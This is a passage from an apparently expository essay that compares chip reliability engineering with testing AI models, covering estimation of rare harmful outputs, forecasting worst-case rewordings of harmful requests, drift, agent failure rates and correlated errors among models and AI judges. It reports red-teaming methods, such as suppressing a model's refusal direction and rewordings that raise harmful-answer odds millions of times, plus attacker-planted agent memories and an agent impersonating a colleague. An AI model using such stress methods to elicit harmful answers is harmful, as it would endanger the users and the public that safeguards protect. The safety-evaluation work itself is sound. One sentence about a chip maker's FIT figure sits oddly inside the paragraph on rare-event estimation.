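Wu and Hilton first adjusted the estimates with a curve fitted to the known answers, which a tester with a real component would not have. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared the methods on the same problems without that adjustment. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often found no text that produced them, so it gave an estimate of zero. The recombining method avoided zeros but overestimated the rarest outputs. In a safety test, a zero is more dangerous than an overestimate, because a failed search gives the same result as a perfect component.

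Parulekar and Liu also tried a method that reaches a rare output in stages. If one record in ten passes a first threshold, one in ten of those passes a second, and so on through nine stages, the final event has a probability of one in a billion. The tester never has to observe anything rarer than one in ten at any stage. This method was less biased than the recombining method, but its errors varied more from token to token. It also produced some severe underestimates, which they traced to the statistical curve they had assumed for the model's internal numbers. When they penalised underestimates heavily, the recombining method performed better because it tends to overestimate.

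These experiments covered small models, random text and single tokens. Later work deals with whole answers from larger models, where the randomness comes from sampling the model's words. The tester can calculate exact weights in this setting because a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 313 plainly harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer complied with the request in 1.6% of cases. When they drew 10,000 random answers to each request, at least one answer complied for 74% of the requests. To estimate the probability of compliance with fewer samples, they shifted the model's internal numbers so that it refused less often. They then sampled answers from this altered model and weighted each one by its probability under the original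 model divided by its probability under the altered one. This matched ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of one in 10,000.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated much lower probabilities. They trained an altered copy of the model to produce the rare event, and tested the method on more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. In the setting that was easiest to check, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events rarer than one in ten million, even counting the training of the copy. Once the copy was trained, each estimate on the smaller of the two models tested needed only 128 samples. For events rarer than one in ten million, 95% of the estimates were typically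 within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. That is a wide margin, but raising the assumed activation energy from 0.5 to 1.0 eV changed the chip maker's FIT figure by a factor of 22.

Long answers are difficult because the weight of an answer is the product of the weights of its tokens. If the original model gives each token a probability only 10% higher than the altered copy does, a 200-token answer has a weight of about 190 million and can outweigh all the others combined. Yang and colleagues therefore monitored the weights during training and held the altered copy closer to the original when the weights became unstable.

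For the hospital model, these methods would estimate *f*(*x*), the chance of failure on a given message. If the model answers with a single word, "urgent" or "routine", the vendor can read the probability of each directly. Neither approach gives *p*(*x*), how often such messages occur in the hospitals' traffic.

### The same stress on different models

Angell and colleagues also had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to trick anyone. They then estimated the chance of a harmful answer to each version. For one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the most harmful rewording had these effects:

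| Model | Chance with original wording | Chance with rewording | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.93 in a million | 19% | about 200,000 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.13 in a million | 28% | about 2 million times |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 200 in a million | 45% | about 2,250 times |

The most harmful rewording was the same sentence for Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-7B. If rewording were a stress like heat, that sentence would have an acceleration factor of 200,000 for one model and 2,250 for the other. The smallest chances in the table are uncertain, since a check with 10,000 ordinary samples would probably show no harmful answers. Even so, a tester could not measure the factor on one model and apply it to another, the way chip makers reuse activation energies across products that share a fabrication process.

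Given these results, testing only one wording of each question is also risky. A vendor might ask its model about chest pain in one standard wording and get a miss rate close to zero, while patients use dozens of other wordings.

### Forecasting the worst case from a small sample

A pass or fail result gives little information about how close the component came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead used the probability of an unwanted answer, which can rise from one in a billion to one in a thousand before any test shows a failure. They found that the highest probability in a set of queries grows fairly regularly with the size of the set, and used this to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set.

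They convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least as high. If the points lie on a straight line, they extend the line to rarer scores. On this scale, each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides −log *p* for the worst query by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 messages has a one-in-a-million chance of being missed, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. In base 10, −log *p* has fallen from 6 to 4, so the factor is 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 again gives about 2.7, or a chance of one in 460 for the worst of 10,000 messages. For the worst of 100,000, a single day's traffic, the chance is about one in 60.

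Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance, fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 of them, and forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence per substance. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. The method underestimated the true value in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

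A smaller test sampled full answers and checked them for a telltale keyword. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query's chance of producing the keyword would exceed one half. Such forecasts are useful as warnings, but a factor of ten either way is a large error for a hospital that needs to know whether to expect 30 missed emergencies a year or 300.

The method is based on extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in big samples behave. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the one that gives a straight line. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) identifies two ways the forecast can go wrong. The line may bend beyond the tested range, or the small sample may lack the kinds of task that score highest in service. On natural prompts, the highest scores in the larger set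 lay above the fitted line, so the forecast was too low.

The second problem could easily affect the hospitals. If one message in 20,000 comes from a patient describing a rare drug reaction, a sample of 1,000 messages has only a 5% chance of including one. A day's traffic contains about five. If the model handles such messages badly, the ten highest scores in the sample will probably not show this, even if they fit a line well.

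Angell and colleagues replaced the fixed harmful sentences with their own estimates of the chance of any harmful answer. They used 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but the larger set was only a little more than twice the size of the smaller one. They also divided the rewordings at random, so most of the original requests must have had versions in both sets, which made prediction easier than it would be for entirely new requests.

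Jones and colleagues forecast at most three orders of magnitude beyond their samples, and they always drew the samples and the larger sets they were forecasting from the same source. They did not test what happens when users change their questions, and they note that people trying to misuse a model will adapt to it.

### The missing physics of failure

The straight line in these forecasts resembles the one that chip engineers draw through failure times at different temperatures. Chip engineers can explain their line by the energy that atoms need to move, and they can open a failed chip to check whether the expected mechanism caused the damage. Extreme value theory applies to floods and insurance claims as well as to language models because it does not describe causes, so a tester cannot use it to check whether failures in the test and in service have the same cause.

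A law for the hospital model would have to start from what causes its misses. Suppose researchers found that the model adds up evidence from certain words and marks a message as urgent when the total passes a threshold. The vendor could then measure the totals for ordinary urgent messages and calculate how often they would fall below the threshold. It could also check that the harder test messages were missed because their totals were too low. The staged method of Parulekar and Liu already uses a model's internal numbers, but it fits a general-purpose curve to them without explaining why they vary.

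Researchers can calculate the probability of rare outputs from structure alone for one very simple kind of network, a wide network with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Parulekar and Liu cite 2026 work showing that this calculation can be more accurate than sampling, including for some rare events. These networks are untrained, however, and the calculation relies on a regularity that training may destroy.

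Interpretability researchers have worked out parts of how trained networks produce their outputs. To make their models refuse less often, Angell and colleagues relied on earlier work that traced refusal largely to a single pattern in a model's internal numbers. They had to calculate this pattern separately for each model, and they still had to sample answers and weight them to estimate how often a model would comply.

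Findings of this kind might help the vendor sort the hospital model's misses by cause, as chip makers do first when they analyse failed parts. The vendor would next measure how the frequency of each cause changes as messages get harder, and show that the relationship still holds in ordinary traffic. Chips wear out through the same mechanisms in product after product, but the vendor would have to find out whether the mechanisms behind its model's misses persist even through the next round of training.

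## Does a learned component have a bathtub curve?

A learned component's failure rate can fall after release and rise again later, as a chip's does, but the causes are different. It falls when people fix flaws, and it rises when the inputs or the correct answers for them change. If neither happens, it stays level for as long as the component is in use.

Engineers usually measure a chip's age in hours of operation. A learned component has at least three kinds of age: the time since its release, the number of times people have used it, and how far it is into a single long task. Its failure rate may vary differently with each.

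### Burn-in and staged rollout

Burn-in removes the weak units from a batch of chips, but copies of a model are identical, so burn-in can remove only bad servers. A model also stays in service after it misses an emergency, so its failure rate does not fall unless somebody changes the model.

Staged rollout is more useful. The vendor gives a new model a small share of the traffic, watches for failures, and increases the share if few occur. Suppose it starts with 1% of the hospitals' messages, or 1,000 a day, and nurses read all of them. If one message in 5,000 triggers a flaw, the nurses should see about six cases in the first 30 days. A full release would have produced about 600 in the same period. The vendor can then correct the flaw in every copy before the other 99% of messages reach the new model.

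A small first stage will miss rare flaws. A flaw that affects one message in 300,000 has only a 10% chance of appearing in the first 30,000. The first stage can also miss a common flaw if its messages are unrepresentative, such as when they all come from a hospital where almost nobody writes in language B. Somebody also has to check the answers. Pan and colleagues recommend limiting early use of AI systems to tasks where a person confirms the result, which makes failures less harmful and easier to notice.

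### Reliability growth on California's roads

Pan and colleagues looked for reliability growth, the fall in the failure rate as developers fix flaws, in the reports that California requires from companies testing driverless cars. They counted disengagements, in which a car leaves autonomous mode, usually because the safety driver takes over. Four companies had 479 of these between December 2017 and November 2019. The yearly changes below follow from the monthly trends that Pan and colleagues estimated:

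| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Change per year | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −22% | −47% to +13% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −58% | −68% to −44% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −83% | −94% to −53% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +10% | −36% to +89% |

The ranges allow for clustering of disengagements. The variance of Waymo's monthly counts was about twice what would be expected if disengagements happened independently, and Pony AI's was about three times, perhaps because a new route or a change in the fleet caused several disengagements at once. Waymo's decline looks close to significant if clustering is ignored. Once Pan and colleagues allowed for it, they could not distinguish Waymo's trend from no change, but the improvements at Cruise and Pony AI remained.

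Waymo had the lowest rate of the four, about one disengagement per 12,000 miles, so the lack of a clear trend does not mean that its cars were worse. Zoox had driven only about 98,000 miles, too few to show much about its trend. Even a clear decline is hard to interpret, because easier routes or more patient safety drivers would also reduce disengagements. The count also leaves out dangerous moments when nobody took over.

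Reliability growth is possible here because the cars' software changed throughout those two years. Pan and colleagues treat every retraining or change of policy as a repair, and compare the failure rate before and after it. Chip makers rarely repair chips already in service, so the early part of a chip's bathtub curve describes one unchanging design, whereas the equivalent curve for a driverless car covers a series of designs and also reflects the work of the people who revise them.

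### Drift

Drift can raise the failure rate even if the model doesn't change. When a new drug comes into use, patients may report side effects that weren't in the hospital model's training data. The right answers can also change, for example if the hospitals reclassify a symptom from routine to urgent.

The best-known study of such ageing is *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, by Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022). They trained four standard kinds of model on each of 32 datasets covering weather, airline delays, hospital waiting times and share prices. For each of the 128 combinations of model and dataset, they simulated 20,000 deployments, training a model on one year of data and testing it on data from a randomly chosen later date. Errors grew with the model's age in 91% of the combinations.

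Some models got worse gradually, while others stayed accurate for a long time and then deteriorated abruptly. In some cases the typical error hardly changed but the spread of errors widened. One neural network began to fail after about a year, while a simpler linear model trained on the same data remained accurate. Vela and colleagues had chosen records without sudden changes, so a vendor could not have predicted these failures by watching the data alone.

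These were simulations with small models that predicted numbers, and the 91% figure is easy to misuse. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a review of AI in the study of tissue samples, points out that the figure does not estimate the share of deployed tools that will degrade, and describes degradation as a risk rather than a certainty.

A more recent measurement comes from the US Veterans Health Administration, which uses a score to estimate each patient's risk of going into hospital or dying within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) used a fixed formula to recalculate the score for more than five million veterans a year from 2016 to 2020. Among the 10% of veterans with the highest scores each year, the share who went into hospital or died within 90 days fell from 18.3% in 2016 to 14.3% in 2020.

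The change was sudden. Kolla and colleagues found no significant drift between 2016 and 2018, and most of the shifts in the patients' data came with the COVID-19 pandemic, when office visits fell and telehealth grew. A chip maker can estimate from laboratory tests roughly when wear will set in, but the health system could not have used the formula to predict that its patients' behaviour would change in 2020.

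Whether the score got worse also depends on what counts as a failure. The share of all veterans who were hospitalised or died fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, which accounts for almost all of the drop from 18.3% to 14.3%. The score flagged about 48% of these patients in both years. If a failure means a patient whom the score failed to flag, as in the hospital example, the failure rate fell from 1.94% of veterans to 1.54%. Similarly, in a summer with few emergencies, the hospitals' model would miss fewer of them per million messages without having become any better at recognising them.

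Unlike wear, drift can also reverse. If the model handles messages about flu badly, its failure rate will rise every winter and fall every spring. Zheng, Clark and colleagues wrote in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) that records of gradual degradation, common for products such as tyres, were "not yet seen in AI reliability". The veterans' data now provide one long record, but it covers a formula with fixed coefficients, a much simpler component than a language model.

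### The number of uses

If the hospital model handles each message separately and the mix of messages does not change, its failure rate stays constant with use. This corresponds to the flat part of the bathtub curve, with no wear-out phase after it.

The argument does not apply to an AI agent that keeps notes between tasks. Pan and colleagues describe agents that rely on outdated memories or on false ones planted by an attacker. If wrong notes accumulate, the agent's failure rate may rise with use, much as a chip's rises with wear. However, an engineer can return the agent to its original state by deleting the notes. Testing 1,000 tasks, each with a fresh agent, does not show how an agent will perform on its thousandth task with notes accumulated from the earlier ones.

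The people who use a component can change too. *From model failure to system harm*, a review of safety in healthcare AI, cites studies in which staff accepted fewer alerts as the alerts kept coming. If the nurses at the hospitals stop trusting the model when it marks a patient as urgent, more patients will wait too long, even if the model misses no more emergencies than before.

### A half-life for AI agents

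An agent may work on one task for hours, so engineers want to know whether it becomes more or less likely to fail as it works. Most of the evidence comes from METR, an organisation that gives AI agents tasks, mainly in software, and records or estimates how long each task takes a skilled person. An agent's 50% horizon is the task length, in human time, at which it succeeds half the time.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a constant failure rate fitted METR's results reasonably well. Under this model, an agent with a 50% horizon of *h* succeeds at a task of length *t* with probability

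S(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

The 50% horizon is then a half-life. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks will complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, METR had measured horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord suggested that success decays with task length because a long task consists of many smaller ones, and failing any of them fails the whole task.

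In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew this hypothesis after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to the same kind of data. The Weibull curve, which engineers also use for chip lifetimes, has the form

S(*t*) = exp[−(*t*/*s*)^*k*]

where *s* sets the time scale and *k* is the shape. The failure rate falls during a task if *k* is below 1, stays level if *k* is 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. Hamilton's estimates were below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. At a shape of 0.6 the failure rate falls by about a quarter each time the time on the task doubles, and at 0.37 by about a third. Ord took this as evidence that agents which survive the start of a task become less likely to fail, and that the effect is stronger in people.

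METR itself uses a third curve, the log-logistic, S(*t*) = 1/[1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*], which fits the data about as well as the Weibull. The choice between them hardly matters near the middle but matters enormously for reliable work. For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, the three curves give these task lengths:

| Success rate | Constant rate | Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | Log-logistic, *β* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
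| 20% | 23 hours | 41 hours | 40 hours |
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 31 seconds | 6 minutes |
| 99.9% | 52 seconds | 0.7 seconds | 36 seconds |

In this example the Weibull and log-logistic curves differ by a factor of 12 at 99% success and by more than 50 at 99.9%. For METR's actual data, Ord gives a factor of 20 at 99%. Testers would need many short tasks to find out which curve is right. By the rule of three, showing 99.9% success with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 tasks without a failure, but METR's two public data sets have only 170 and 228 tasks.

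### Easy and hard tasks together

All three curves describe success across many different tasks, which is not the same as the risk during one task. Suppose an agent takes on 1,000 hard tasks, at which it fails at a constant rate of 1 per hour, and 1,000 easy ones, at which it fails at 0.1 per hour. The average rate at the start is 0.55 per hour. After three hours about 50 hard tasks and 741 easy ones are still going well, and the average rate among them is

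(50 × 1 + 741 × 0.1) / 791 ≈ 0.16 per hour

The overall rate has fallen by more than two-thirds, although the rate for each task has stayed the same. The hard tasks correspond to the weak chips in a new batch, and the agent has not become more reliable.

Ord had already warned in a 2025 footnote that a mixture of tasks could produce this effect. A similar mixture could explain part of the low figure for humans, since METR's human results pool people of different abilities. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that any log-logistic curve with *β* of 1 or less, and any Weibull curve with a shape below 1, could come from tasks that each have a constant failure rate, or even from tasks whose failure rates rise. More tasks would make the curve more precise but would not settle which explanation is right, so Hamilton's fits cannot establish that agents become less likely to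 fail as a task goes on.

### What repeated runs can add

Zhao's solution is to run the same task more than once. Suppose each of the 2,000 tasks lasts one hour. The agent succeeds on a single run 64% of the time and on both of two runs 48% of the time. If the tasks lasted two hours instead, the agent would also succeed on a single run 48% of the time. At a constant failure rate, two separate hours on a task are as risky as two hours in a row. If the rate rises during a task, two one-hour runs are safer than one two-hour run, and if it falls, they are riskier. This comparison works even when easy and hard tasks are mixed.

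Zhao applied it to METR's records, and the 95% interval did not indicate a falling rate for any model. For five leading models in the older data set, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the intervals indicated a rising rate. Zhao also cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría, who found that the 50% horizon for succeeding in all of four runs is about 2.3 times shorter than for a single run. It would be four times shorter with a constant failure rate, and shorter still with a falling one.

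The evidence for a rising rate is less solid than the evidence against Ord's revised conclusion. In the newer data set, Zhao could compare runs started at different times for only five leading models, and three of them showed a rising rate. When Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, none of ten leading models showed a rising rate. Runs of the same task might also succeed or fail together because they shared a computer system, which would look like a rising rate.

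The method also assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. But a two-hour task may be harder from the first minute. If difficulty grows faster than human time, the results will look like a rising failure rate even if the agent is equally likely to fail at every moment of a given task. Testers could separate the two explanations by giving an agent the same task cut off at several lengths, but METR's data contain no such tests.

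### Watching each step

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a task in which every step could be checked. Each model was given a list of words with a number for each. At each turn it received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most of the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs.

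The chance of an error at each step grew as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, some of them wrong. The more wrong answers they put in, the worse the model did at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were right, it did worse at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the record mattered too. Larger models were just as susceptible to their own mistakes. Models trained to reason at length before answering were largely unaffected and could carry out far more steps. GPT-5 managed more than 2,100 in a single turn.

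Only part of this effect raises the failure rate, which engineers define over runs that have not yet failed. Those runs contain no earlier mistakes for the model to copy, so only the length of the record can make the first mistake more likely. If the agent has a chance to recover after a mistake, copying makes recovery less likely.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) has the same problem. It reports that average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, but these averages include steps taken after the first error, when a run had often already gone wrong. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, success declined with length roughly as a constant error rate would predict.

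*Beyond pass@1* (2026) claims, based on 23,392 runs with ten models, that reliability declines faster than a constant failure rate predicts. Qwen3 30B does show this, succeeding on 76% of short tasks but 22% of tasks about four times as long, where a constant rate would give 33%. But the average over all ten models fell more slowly than a constant rate predicts, from 76% to 51% rather than to about 34%. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce this slower decline. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats a constant, independent error rate as a useful starting assumption that nobody has confirmed. It describes runs as tending either to go well or to derail completely.

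Researchers also have to decide when a failure happens. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes a run that went wrong near the beginning but failed at the end. The agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some files were. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

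Wang and colleagues used an AI model to locate the first fault in each of 95 failed runs. The median first fault came 18% of the way through the run, and the visible failure typically came after a further 67% of the run. Whether failures appear to cluster early or late therefore depends on whether engineers date them by the first fault or by the visible symptom. Neither method gives a failure rate here, because the study examined only runs that failed. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure appeared, so a second system that checked the record might have caught many of these errors in time.

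### Long conversations

A conversation is also a long task, and the user can make it harder at any point. In *Time-To-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) asked nine models 700 questions and kept the conversations in which the first answer was right. They then challenged the model up to eight times, for example by claiming that experts disagreed, and recorded when it first gave a wrong answer. The data cover 36,951 turns.

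Li and colleagues found that abrupt changes between one prompt and the next greatly increased the risk of a wrong answer, multiplying GPT-4o's failure rate by about 4.7 in one analysis. More total change since the start of the conversation seemed to protect the models, and Li and colleagues suggest that models adapt. A simpler explanation may be that conversations that last longer have more time to accumulate change. Li and colleagues also report that the quarter of conversations with the most accumulated change failed after a median of 4.2 rounds, compared with nearly eight for low-risk ones, which is hard to reconcile with a protective effect.

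The researchers wrote all the challenges, so the failure rate at each turn reflects their choice of prompts as well as the models' behaviour. A chatbot that answers patients' questions might have a quite different curve. Even if no single curve fits every chatbot, a failure rate that depends on the conversation can still be useful. Li and colleagues built a monitor that estimated the risk of failure in the next two turns, and tested it on 140 recorded conversations. It gave an alert before the first wrong answer in 76% of the conversations that failed, typically two turns ahead, and a false alarm in 19% of the others.

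## Do copies of a model fail independently?

Copies of a model contain the same numbers, so they misread the same messages. Running a second copy protects the hospitals against a broken server but not against a misread phrase. A second, different model helps more, but it usually shares many of the first one's mistakes. The hospitals can find out how many only by running both models on the same messages.

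### One draw from the training process

The chip maker's 231 units are separate draws from a production process, so they support a claim about chips that nobody tested, whereas a million copies of a model are a single draw from a training process. If the hospital model handles three million random messages without a miss, the vendor can make a strong claim about that model but can say very little about the next one it trains, even with the same training recipe.

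Often the vendor needs only the first claim, because it can sell exactly the model it tested, whereas a chip maker sells different chips from the ones it stressed and so has to generalise. A claim about the recipe matters if the vendor wants to retrain often and test less each time. By the chip maker's arithmetic, the vendor would have to train 230 models and find that all met the target to say with 90% confidence that at most 1% of models from this recipe fall short. If it trained ten and all passed, it could say with the same confidence only that at most 21% fall short.

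Repeated training runs are the closest counterpart to production lots. Training starts from random numbers and usually takes the examples in random order, so two runs of the same recipe produce different models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten runs at each of five model sizes, using the same data and settings. Average accuracy was generally consistent from run to run, but the runs often disagreed about individual questions. By the end of training, their agreement was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For four-choice questions with evenly spread answers, that means giving the same answer about 62% of the time. If larger models behave similarly, a vendor could retrain its model and get the same overall score, but the new model could miss different messages.

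Two of the 50 runs were outliers in accuracy. Both were among the ten runs of the largest model, and in both the training error had jumped suddenly partway through. Two in ten is weak evidence of how often the training recipe produces such runs, since the 95% confidence interval is 3% to 56%. The models were also tiny by current standards, with at most 410 million parameters, because the team lacked the resources to train larger ones repeatedly.

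### Why redundancy works for hardware

Engineers protect systems against physical failures by duplicating parts. Suppose three computers do the same calculation and vote on the result, and each goes wrong with probability *p*. The vote fails only if at least two go wrong together, which has a probability of about 3*p*² if they fail independently. Butler and Finelli set *p* at one in a million, so the vote fails about three times in a trillion calculations. At one calculation per second, that is a probability of about one in 100 million per hour. Without independence, the vote's failure probability could be anywhere from zero to about one in 100 per hour.

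Independence is a reasonable assumption for physical faults if the computers sit in separate boxes with separate power supplies, electrical isolation and good shielding. A weak wire in one box then has no effect on the others. Even so, one cause can still make several units fail together, which is called a common-cause failure. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

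Software copies share every design flaw. Avizienis, a leading advocate of redundant software, warned that copying a program also copies its dormant faults. As a remedy, he and others proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write different programs to the same specification and the system chooses its output by a vote among their results.

The hospitals could try something similar by running two different models and treating a message as urgent if either one marks it. The chance that both miss a message is

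P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first did)

Suppose each model misses one message in 1,000. If their misses are independent, the second model misses one in 1,000 of the messages the first one misses, so both miss one message in a million. That is one missed emergency every ten days, about what the vendor promised. If the models share a tenth of their misses, both miss one message in 10,000, or ten a day. Two identical copies miss the same messages, so the hospitals still have 100 missed emergencies a day.

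The better two models are, the smaller the proportion of their misses they would share if they failed independently. Independent models that each miss one message in 100 would share 1% of their misses, while those that each miss one in 100,000 would share only 0.001%.

Butler and Finelli show why testing cannot confirm such a small overlap. Suppose each version of a program fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in ten million hours. Engineers could test for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure. They might then assume the versions fail independently and calculate a failure rate of three in ten billion per hour, which is more than 300 times too low.

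### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs to one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. A program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and then ran on a million more. Knight and Leveson compared its 241 outputs on each test with those of a trusted reference program.

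Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when about 126 would be expected if they failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and the programmers had made these mistakes separately. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the programs used. Others forgot one of the two possible arrangements when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people go wrong in the same places. They did not blame the specification, which had already been debugged through earlier use.

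Avizienis and several former students objected that the experiment's student programmers had worked too casually on too small a problem, and conjectured that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (Knight and Leveson, 1990) answered that the experiment's programs failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments, wherever the critics had published failure rates. The critics had also counted identical faults in the code without testing whether the programs failed on the same inputs. Different faults can cause failures on the same inputs if they affect the same difficult cases. By then, a NASA-led team had also tested 20 programs, written by a method close to the one the critics favoured, and rejected the hypothesis that they failed independently. Its report, *An experimental evaluation of software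 redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, makes the same contrast with hardware, where redundancy improves reliability because parts wear out independently.

Voting could still be useful despite the results of both experiments. *N-version design versus one good version* (Hatton, 1997) estimates from Knight and Leveson's data that a vote among three versions fails five to nine times less often than a single typical version, and argues that this reduction justifies the cost where failures are expensive. Daniels and Tudor caution that the estimate depends on that one experiment.

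The benefit of voting varies a great deal. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) averaged over every possible trio of the 27 programs and found that voting reduced failures by a factor of 19. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the factor would have been more than 600. Without the worst program, it was 11. In the NASA data, the factor ranged from 2 to 64 across six test conditions, and it was lowest in the condition where the programs were most reliable. Engineers can't count on the benefit growing as programs improve, although Hatton had expected it to.

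### Programs written by AI

Writing several versions of a program used to be expensive, but AI has made it cheap. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the missile experiment with AI agents as the programmers. It combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages in 69 attempts, 48 of which passed the 200 entry tests.

In the million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, when about 115 joint failures would be expected if the programs failed independently. Changing the language did not prevent this. The 13 Pascal programs alone had 419 joint failures, when fewer than three would be expected. The most common fault was again a geometric error. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, but a smaller circle can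 sometimes contain them.

Voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of the reduction came from outvoting a single program that failed more than 10,000 times. Picking one good program would have worked better than voting, since 27 of the 48 never failed, including every admitted program from one of the five agent systems. But developers would not usually know in advance which system that was.

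*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all the programs, voting achieved less than 30% of the improvement expected from independence. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the request.

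### Shared errors between language models

The hospitals would use models to read messages rather than to write programs, but models also share errors when they answer questions directly. The largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), examined 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or of similar design agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

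This measure shows how often two models agree when both are wrong, but the hospitals need to know how often both are wrong. The hospital model has only two possible answers, so two models that miss the same emergency always give the same wrong answer.

Joint mistakes also limit the accuracy of a majority vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting did not reveal which one. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, a majority would be right more than 99% of the time.

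Researchers often express this loss as the number of independent votes that a panel is worth. For *n* voters whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ* (0 for unrelated errors, 1 for identical ones), a standard formula gives

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten AI judges, which are language models that grade the output of other systems. At that correlation, ten judges are worth about 3.5 independent ones, and an unlimited number would be worth fewer than five. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine judges from seven model families is worth 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes, and finds almost no benefit from adding judges beyond the fifth.

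In forecasting, errors seem to overlap even more. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, which by the same formula makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent models. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. But human forecasters face the same surprises and their errors typically correlate at only 0.1 to 0.3.

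The vendor might want to save the clinicians thousands of hours by having a second model grade the hospital model's answers. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. Such a grader would overlook the misses it shares with the hospital model.

### Two agents on the same task

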